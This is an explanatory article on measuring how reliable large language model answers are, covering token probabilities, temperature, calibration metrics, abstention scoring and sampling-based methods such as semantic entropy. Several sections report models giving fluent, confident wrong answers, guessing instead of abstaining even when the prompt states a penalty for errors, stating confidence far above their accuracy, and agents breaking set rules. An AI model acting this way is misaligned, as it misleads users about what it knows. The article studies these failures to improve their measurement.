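# Measuring the reliability of large language models from the uncertainty of their answers, with one sample or many

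## How a language model produces an answer, and what its user can see

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. People ask these models factual questions on almost every subject, and the models answer many of them correctly, but the wrong answers tend to read just like the right ones. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to warn users by giving each answer a score that rises with the chance of error. It is concerned with reliability, which is how well a user can tell in advance which answers will be right, and whether the model behaves the same way when someone repeats a question or changes it slightly. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of questions the model answers correctly. If a model gets nine questions in ten right but the user can't tell which one is wrong, the user has to check all ten.

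Researchers disagree about where the score should come from. Some ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Others use the probability the model assigned to the words of a single answer, ask the model to state how sure it is, or train a second model to judge the first one's answers. The methods available to a user depend on how the model generates text and how much of that process its provider exposes.

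### A fluent wrong answer

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses the trivia question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" as an illustration. Suppose a user asks this of a closed model, one that a company runs on its own servers without revealing its inner workings, and it answers "Zeus was the patron god of Corinth." The sentence is grammatical and unhedged, but the expected answer is Olympia, the site of Zeus's great sanctuary. A user who doesn't already know this can't tell from the sentence that the answer is wrong.

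Errors of this kind persist in the strongest systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that models have become better at recalling facts, but that even leading ones give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates". They put no percentage on "significant". Their supporting evidence is a chart of scores from November 2025 on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions, so it doesn't cover the models that companies released in 2026. They also point to users' tendency to trust confident-sounding output uncritically, which makes a fluent error worse than a clumsy one. (By "reliability" they mean something broader than the sense above: whether a system functions as its developer or user intends.)

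Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives hallucination rates from 22% to 94% for 26 top models on one new accuracy benchmark. A hallucination is, roughly, false information that a model presents as fact. The range is too wide for one number to describe "leading models", and a rate on a hard benchmark is a poor guide to what a user will meet on ordinary questions. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran a test closer to ordinary use, with more than 22,000 prompts about public services such as tax and benefits. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but that the chatbots attempted every query and rarely said they didn't know. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, falsely stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

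With a usable uncertainty score, an application could flag the sentence about Corinth for the reader or decline to answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists three more options: checking the answer against an outside source, passing the question to a stronger model, or handing the case to a human expert. All of these need a cut-off, which withholds many correct answers if it is strict and lets through errors like the one about Corinth if it is lax. How useful a score is for this purpose depends on whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones (discrimination) and whether its numbers match the observed share of right answers (calibration).

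### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model takes in the question and whatever it has already generated, and computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one of these and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. If asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might give a high probability to "Charles"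 and then, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. If $x$ is the question and the answer $\mathbf{s}$ consists of the tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$, then

$$p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)=\prod_i p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x),$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for all the answer's tokens before the $i$-th.

For Zeus, with invented numbers, suppose the model answers in a single word and its first token is "Olymp" with probability 0.5, "Cor" with 0.4 or "Athens" with 0.1. "Olymp" can only be followed by "ia", so Olympia has probability 0.5. "Cor" is followed by "inth" with probability 0.75 or "fu" with 0.25, so Corinth has probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and Corfu has 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Athens is complete after one token and has probability 0.1.

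The 0.3 is the probability that the model produces the word "Corinth", not the probability that Zeus was the patron god of Corinth. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. As Jurafsky and Martin describe these stages, neither makes the probability of a string equal to the probability that the string is true. The two may still correlate well enough to be useful, but that has to be tested by experiment.

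An answer's probability also depends on its wording. "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" give the same answer, but the model assigns each string its own probability, and the longer string has more factors below 1 to multiply. Even when a model's probability is concentrated on one fact, it can be spread over dozens of phrasings. Many recent models also generate intermediate reasoning, which also consists of tokens, before the answer. In this field, a sample is one complete output, including any such reasoning.

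### Why the same question gets different answers

Greedy decoding, the simplest way to pick a token, always takes the most probable one. In the Zeus example it gives "Olymp", then "ia", every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers rarely use it with large models, because it produces generic and repetitive text. The usual alternative is random sampling, in which the software draws each token in proportion to its probability. With the invented numbers above, a user who asked about Zeus many times would get "Corinth" about three times in ten. A user who asks only once can't know whether the answer was the most probable one.

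Plain random sampling has its own defect. A real vocabulary contains a great many improbable tokens, and together they have enough probability that the software picks one fairly often and the sentence goes strange. Temperature is the common remedy. The software divides every logit by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before it applies softmax:

$$\mathbf{y}=\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{u}/\tau),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of logits and $\mathbf{y}$ the resulting probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Below 1 the probable tokens gain at the expense of the others: in the textbook's example the leading word goes from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. At 10 the four words are nearly level. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

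Lowering the temperature doesn't always make a wrong answer rarer, because temperature acts on each token and not on the answer as a whole. In the Zeus example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of Corinth from 30% to 34%, because "Cor" becomes only a little less likely relative to "Olymp", while "inth" becomes much more likely relative to "fu" as the token after "Cor". At 0.1, the share drops to about 10%.

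Greedy decoding in principle gives the same string for the same input, but a user who sets the temperature of a hosted model to zero can still get different answers to identical requests. In a September 2025 post excerpted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the main cause is varying server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together. The company rejected a common explanation that rounding errors combine with parallel processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

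Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports repeatable output with an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running language models. The method also works at temperatures above zero if the user fixes the seed, the number that starts off the random draws. Repeatability is only half of reliability, because a server can return the wrong answer "Corinth" a hundred times in a row.

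Methods that measure uncertainty by asking a question repeatedly depend on variation between the answers. At temperature zero the answers barely vary, so these methods usually sample at a higher temperature. Wang and Zhang point out that the answer the user reads often comes from a separate, low-temperature run. In that case, the score describes the spread of answers the user never sees, and it may not apply to the one on the screen.

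### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

Lin and colleagues draw a distinction here that is easy to miss. *Uncertainty* belongs to the question. They write it $U(x)$, and it measures how widely the model's possible answers to $x$ scatter. *Confidence* belongs to a question together with one particular answer, and they write it $C(x,\mathbf{s})$. The textbook measure of uncertainty is entropy,

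$$U(x)=-\sum_{\mathbf{s}}p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)\log p(\mathbf{s}\mid x),$$

and the basic measure of confidence is the probability of the answer itself, the product given earlier. *Entropy* is zero if the model can give only one answer, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

With natural logarithms, the entropy of the Zeus question is about 1.17, not far below the 1.39 that four equally likely answers would give. The entropy is the same whether the user received "Olympia" or "Corinth", but the confidence is 0.5 for "Olympia" and 0.3 for "Corinth". A high $U(x)$ is therefore a reason to be wary of any answer the model returns to this question, but the user can't tell from it which of two answers to reject. In their question-answering experiments, Lin and colleagues found that confidence was the better indicator of whether a given response was correct, and they criticise earlier work for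 using uncertainty instead.

According to *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024), much of the field treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as more or less interchangeable. Wang and Zhang define them separately but then, to compare methods on one scale, convert every uncertainty score into a confidence score by reversing its order. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means that a published "confidence" figure may be a property of the question rather than of the answer, and that two different answers to the same question could have the same figure.

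Uncertainty can be high because a question has more than one defensible answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It comes from the question, so a better model wouldn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more or better training can reduce it. Most scores measure the total of the two, so a high score on the Eagles question may lead a user to check a good answer.

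### Three levels of access

All the quantities above exist somewhere in the provider's computers, but how much of them a user can see varies.

A user who runs a model on their own hardware can see everything, including the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. Some providers return token probabilities along with the text but withhold the weights and hidden states. Others return only the text, and researchers call a model accessed this way a black box. Each level of access includes the ones below it, so someone with the weights can also use any method that works on text.

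Much of the literature divides methods only into white-box and black-box. Wang and Zhang, for instance, class methods that use token probabilities as white-box, together with methods that use hidden states. The difference matters a good deal to a customer of a closed model, because an interface may return token probabilities but will almost never return hidden states. Wang and Zhang also observe that many mainstream commercial models expose neither, which often leaves black-box methods as the only option.

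The provider decides the level of access, and the user decides how many answers to request. Combining the levels of access with the choice of one answer or several gives six cases, shown here with one method for each.

| | Text only | Token probabilities | Weights and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One sample** | Verbalized confidence: the model states in its output how sure it is | Sequence probability: the product of the answer's token probabilities | Hidden-state probe: a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal numbers |
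| **Many samples** | Discrete semantic entropy: sort the answers by meaning, count them, and compute the entropy of the counts | Semantic entropy: the same sorting, with each meaning weighted by the probabilities of its answers | Hidden-state spread: how far apart the answers lie in the model's internal numbers |

A method that needs only one sample may still need more than black-box access, though people often assume otherwise. As the top row shows, sequence probability needs only one answer, but a user who sees only text can't compute it. Methods that sample many answers can also need more than text. Lin and colleagues point out that semantic entropy in its original form uses the model's token-level numbers, which a black-box user doesn't have. Wang and Zhang compute it from the counts alone. Two papers can therefore both report "semantic entropy" but assume different levels of access.

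When a user prompts a model to list several candidate answers in one reply, each with a probability, the reply still counts as one sample because the model generated one output. Adding a helper model doesn't change the level of access to the model being measured. To sort answers by meaning, researchers commonly use a small separate model that predicts whether one sentence implies another. It would group "Olympia" with "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and leave "Corinth" on its own. Whoever runs the helper can see its probabilities, but the closed model still supplies only text. The same is true with an external calibrator, a second model trained to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer is correct. If the calibrator takes only text as input, it belongs in the top-left cell beside verbalized confidence.

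The user with the sentence about Corinth is in the left-hand column and can choose the row. They can work with the one answer, by asking the model how sure it is or by giving the answer to a calibrator, or they can ask the question again. Ten answers at temperature 1 would contain about five Olympias and three Corinths, which gives a rough estimate, from text alone, of the probabilities that the provider keeps back. If the true probability of Corinth is 0.3, the number of Corinths in ten answers falls between one and five in about 92% of cases. A tighter estimate requires paying for more answers.

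## How reliability is measured apart from accuracy

Each method in the table assigns a number to an answer or a question. To test whether these numbers are useful, researchers give the model questions with known answers and compare each number with whether the model answered correctly. For the $i$-th answer, let $c_i$ be the confidence score, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the average of the $y_i$ and does not depend on the $c_i$.

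Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability only. In their view, a system behaves reliably when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and declines to answer or calls in a human. Most benchmarks would mark that response as a failure.

### Two models that are right equally often

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.7 to every answer, while Model B gives 0.95 to its seven right answers and 0.6 to its three wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair to show why calibration alone isn't enough.

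To measure discrimination, take every pair made up of one right answer and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher score. That share is the AUROC (the full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from another way of computing the same number):

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big),$$

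where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Model B ranks all of them correctly, so its AUROC is 1. For Model A every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. Rabanser and colleagues print the formula without the half-point for ties, and on that version Model A would get 0. Ties are common when a model states its confidence in round numbers, so the convention matters.

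The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into $B$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence $\bar c_b$ in each bin with the share of right answers $\bar y_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\big|.$$

$N$ is the number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$. All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7, so its ECE is 0. Model B is off by 0.05 on seven answers and by 0.6 on three, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215. ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all ten of Model B's answers would share a bin, and its ECE would drop to 0.145 because underconfidence in some answers would cancel part of the overconfidence in others.

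The Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

| | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| **Model B** | 0.7 | 0.215 | 1 | 0.110 |

Only Model B lets a user drop the errors, though Model A is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score splits into two parts that show why. If every answer in a group has the same confidence, then

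$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\bar c_b-\bar y_b)^2+\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b).$$

The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures how mixed the groups are. Model A's 0.21 comes entirely from the second sum, since its one group contains both right and wrong answers. Model B's 0.110 comes entirely from the first. A developer with some labelled questions can correct Model B's confidences by raising 0.95 and lowering 0.6, which leaves its AUROC unchanged because the answers stay in the same order. Adjusting the confidences can't help Model A, because it gives every answer the same one.

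The Brier score, unlike ECE, is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected score is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$, which is smallest, and so best, when $c=p$. A model can get a perfect ECE by stating its average accuracy for every answer, as Model A does.

When comparing models, though, the Brier score has the drawback that it also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of about 0.048, less than half of Model B's, yet its user can't tell wrong answers from right ones because every answer has the same confidence.

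### Choosing which answers to keep

Real scores fall somewhere between Model A's and Model B's, so a cut-off trades errors against answers. Researchers call this selective answering or selective prediction. With a cut-off $t$, coverage is the share of questions whose answers score at least $t$, and selective error is the share of wrong answers among them:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(t)=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t],\qquad \mathrm{error}(t)=\frac{\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]}.$$

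Consider an invented Model C that also gets 70% right, this time on 100 questions.

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 11 | 19 |

Model C has an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.81, which many people would call good. If the application answers all 100 questions, 30 of the answers are wrong. With a confidence cut-off of 0.7, it answers 70 questions and gets about 16% of them wrong. A cut-off of 0.9 lowers the error rate to 5%, but the application then answers only 40 questions. Compared with answering everything, the user loses 32 right answers to avoid 28 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

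Calibration helps a user set the cut-off. A user who trusts Model C's numbers can choose 0.9 and expect at most about one error in ten. The same user would misread Model B's numbers, because 0.6 suggests that an answer is probably right, but all three answers with that score are wrong. The user would first have to test Model B on labelled questions to learn that the cut-off should be above 0.6.

AUROC doesn't determine the error rate either. If two models have the same AUROC, the one that makes more errors overall will usually have more errors among the answers it keeps at the same coverage. AUROC is also hard to estimate for a very accurate model, because if 98 of 100 answers are right, the estimate depends on only two wrong ones.

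### How accuracy scores reward guessing

A cut-off makes sense only if declining to answer is better than being wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever a model has any chance of being right. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions a model that always guesses will outscore one that says "I don't know".

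The remedy is a penalty for errors, and its size follows from a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,L.$$

This is above zero when $p/(1-p)>L$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, set the two sides equal at $p=t$, which gives

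$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the threshold of 0.75.) Ordinary accuracy is the case $L=0$, where the threshold is zero and answering never scores worse than abstaining. A model can follow the rule only if it has a usable estimate of $p$, so a test with penalties partly measures the quality of the model's uncertainty estimates.

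Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. They argue that adding a few specialist hallucination tests won't help much as long as the tests developers compete on reward bluffing.

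OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. Although o4-mini was two points more accurate, it would score −51 per hundred questions against −4 for the newer model if each correct answer earned one point and one point were deducted for each error. A model that never answered would score zero, better than either. The two-point lead in accuracy is also small relative to the test's noise, since OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

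In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive on four models that were recent at the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This cut the number of errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

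Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of 0, it picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the penalty for an error. They were answering questions on which they were much less than 75% or 90% likely to be right, respectively.

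The experiment supports the claim that accuracy-only scoring discourages a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence for the larger claim that such scoring is why models still guess. A stronger test of that claim would train the same model under both kinds of scoring and compare the results.

### Errors and abstentions in 2026

Some evaluators now publish errors and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models independently of their developers, tests factual recall with 6,000 questions in six broad domains. Its main index adds points for right answers, subtracts as many for wrong ones and leaves abstentions neutral. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means that right and wrong answers are equally common. In the terms above, this is a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above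 50%.

At the launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* counts four of 40 models above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, which the article attributes mainly to its accuracy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. In its figures from April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. The website Live in the Future, which reports these figures second-hand, gives GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. If that is right, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined only about 6%.

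A low hallucination rate isn't an achievement by itself, however, because a model can reach a rate near zero by declining to answer almost everything. In June 2026 the model with the lowest rate at Artificial Analysis, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, or weights, and is tiny by current standards.

These figures also don't measure discrimination. A model's accuracy and abstention rate show only one point on its curve of coverage against error, the point where training set its cut-off for answering. GPT-5.5 might answer nearly every question and still have token probabilities that rank its right answers well above its wrong ones. To find out, a researcher needs a confidence score for every answer.

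### When the prompt or the grading changes the verdict

All these measures depend on grading the answers and reading the confidence correctly. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that neither can be taken for granted. They audited 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three text classification benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. They ran each model on 500 examples per benchmark under each of five prompts, which paraphrased the instructions, reordered them, added three worked examples, changed the output format or framed the task implicitly. The main results come from five of the models, and the results on prompt sensitivity come from ten.

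Karmakar and Chatterjee's most dramatic result came from a grading error. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, the five main models averaged between 71% and 90% accuracy under four of the prompts. Under the fifth, which asked for reasoning before the answer, they fell to between 10% and 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The grading program read only the first character of the output, so it marked any response that began with "The" or "Let" wrong, even if the final answer was correct. Searching the same outputs for the final answer recovered 94% of the lost accuracy, and having each model add a final letter to its existing reasoning recovered all of it.

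Measured calibration depends on how confidence is defined, and papers often leave the definition out. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the first token can serve as the confidence score. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.05, gives "B", "C" and "D" 0.01 each, and puts nearly all the rest on "The". The raw confidence in A is 0.05. If the researcher normalizes it by dividing by the total for the four letters, it is 0.05/0.08, or about 0.63. The expected calibration error is called ECE whichever score is used, but the two versions differed by 0.149 on average across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. In the worst case, the same probabilities from a Mistral model on a sentiment benchmark gave an ECE of 0.891 with raw confidence and 0.066 with normalized confidence.

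The results also depended on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the five models were right between 16% and 29% of the time. The confidence they stated in words was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and it was worse calibrated than their token probabilities. On the four easier benchmarks, the difference in calibration was usually small, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated. A researcher who used only the easier benchmarks could reasonably have concluded that asking these models for their confidence was good enough. Stated confidence could not always be scored. With the paraphrased prompt, the Mistral model gave a readable number in only 0.2% of cases on the sentiment benchmark, although it did so far more often with most other prompts.

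Finally, they measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst prompts, excluding the prompt that had caused grading errors. On the sentiment benchmark, the spread was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice as large. Size didn't predict the spread on any of the five benchmarks, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A DeepSeek model trained to reason before it answers had the widest spread, 92 points. First-character grading may have contributed to this too, since such a model tends not to begin with a letter. The audit covers only small models, so its percentages don't carry over to the large commercial ones, but the same problems with grading and definitions can arise at any size.

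### Reliability over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues take a wider view of reliability, modelled on aviation and nuclear engineering. They study agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps, for example to browse the web or change a flight booking. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. Answer uncertainty covers only part of reliability as they define it.

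| Dimension | What Rabanser and colleagues measure | Does answer uncertainty cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Whether repeated runs of a task succeed or fail alike, take similar steps and use similar resources | In part: the spread of final answers, but not of steps or costs |
| **Robustness** | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | No, unless someone rewords the question between samples |
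| **Predictability** | ECE, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence | Yes |
| **Safety** | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm follows | No |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 research tasks from GAIA, which need web browsing and file handling, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The agents ran each task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected faults. After each task, the agent rated its confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

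Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. A study of 80 models, discussed later, likewise found that accurate models can have poor uncertainty estimates. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get the overall reliability score. They leave out safety because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. They describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, which tends to improve as accuracy does. If anything, this makes the small rise in reliability more striking, because the gain in accuracy should have raised the score too.

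Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. Most agents handled tool faults well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. This is discouraging for a user who wants to filter out errors, because better calibration without better discrimination brings a model closer to Model A.

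The evidence has limits beyond the two benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Of their measures, calibration improved most clearly when they removed the faulty tasks, because a faulty answer key marks a correct and confident solution as wrong, which makes the agent look overconfident. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't let users choose it and ran at their providers' defaults. The reasoning models' repeated runs may therefore include ordinary sampling variation that the other models' runs don't.

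Even so, the results on consistency are directly relevant to methods that ask a question several times. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's outcome consistency on a task as $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of its runs that succeed. If approving a refund is correct, an agent that approves it in three of five runs scores 0.04, while one that refuses it in all five scores 1, the maximum. Outcome consistency was low across models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

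Outcome consistency can be high even when a model's sampled answers vary widely. Suppose a model answers the Zeus question five times and names a different wrong city each time. Its outcome consistency is 1 because it fails every time, but a user who saw all five answers would know to distrust them.

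## Asking many times and measuring how far the answers agree

Methods based on repeated sampling compute a score from how much a model's answers vary. They assume that a model will give the same answer on every run if it has learned a fact well, and different answers if it is guessing. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer", because its training text may well mention him often. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, and each run may pick a different one.

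The approach is attractive mainly because it requires so little. It needs only the model's text output, so it works on closed models. It needs no training or labelled examples, so moving to a new subject doesn't require new training data. It also doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence. A model might give 95% confidence for every answer, but its answers would still vary when it was guessing. The score estimates a definite quantity, the model's own distribution over answers, and each extra sample improves the estimate.

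### Taking a vote

Self-consistency is the simplest version. The user samples $n$ answers, reduces each to its final result and counts how often each result $a$ occurs:

$$\hat p(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a].$$

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) describes self-consistency as originally a way to raise accuracy. Researchers sampled several chains of reasoning for one problem and took a majority vote over the results. The most common result becomes the prediction, and its share of the votes is the self-consistency score, which measures agreement without further sampling.

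Suppose that of ten answers to the Zeus question, six are Olympia, three are Corinth and one is Athens. Self-consistency is 0.6, the share of the most common answer. If a user already has the answer "Corinth" and wants to judge it, the relevant figure is Corinth's share, which is 0.3.

Voting works when a program can match the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. Even then, the program has to treat 26 and 26.00 as the same answer. Two free-form paragraphs almost never match word for word, so counting exact matches would make nearly every long answer look uncertain.

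### Comparing a passage with other versions of itself

SelfCheckGPT handles longer text by scoring each sentence separately. In the original experiment, GPT-3 wrote a main passage at temperature 0 and then 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues compared every sentence of the main passage with all 20 of the others. They tried five ways of doing this. One uses a helper model that estimates the probability that a passage contradicts a sentence, and averages the results:

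$$S(i)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n),$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$-th sentence, $S^n$ is the $n$-th sampled passage and $N$ is 20. Another asks a language model whether each passage supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 14 of the 20 passages fail to support a claim about someone's birthplace and the other six support it, the sentence scores 0.7.

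The other three variants don't directly judge whether the sampled passages support or contradict the sentence. One measures how similar the sentence is to the most similar sentence in each sampled passage. Another generates multiple-choice questions from the sentence and checks whether the sampled passages lead to the same answers. The last fits a simple word-frequency model to all the passages and computes how improbable the sentence is under it.

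For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and human annotators labelled their 1,908 sentences. They judged 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong. Manakul and colleagues report that their method detected false sentences considerably better than scores based on token probabilities. However, the test contained unusually many errors, since almost three in four sentences were at least partly false. The labels were also somewhat uncertain, because two people annotating the same sentence agreed only moderately on which of the three labels to give it, though they agreed rather better on whether it was accurate. The yes-or-no variant also needs a capable model to do the check, which the weaker models the researchers tried couldn't do.

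### Sorting answers by meaning

Contradiction scores can be used to identify doubtful sentences, but they don't provide the distribution over possible answers needed to calculate entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, obtained one by grouping answers with the same meaning. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over strings is 0.94, which suggests considerable doubt. Grouping the two "Paris" answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of only 0.33.

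To compute this semantic entropy, the user first samples several answers to the same question. A helper model then groups them by two-way entailment, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The helper is given the question along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing. It needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group. Kuhn and colleagues checked their helper, a small model called DeBERTa, against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it right 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

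The last step adds up the probabilities within each group $c$ and takes the entropy over groups:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{\mathbf{s}\in c}p(\mathbf{s}\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

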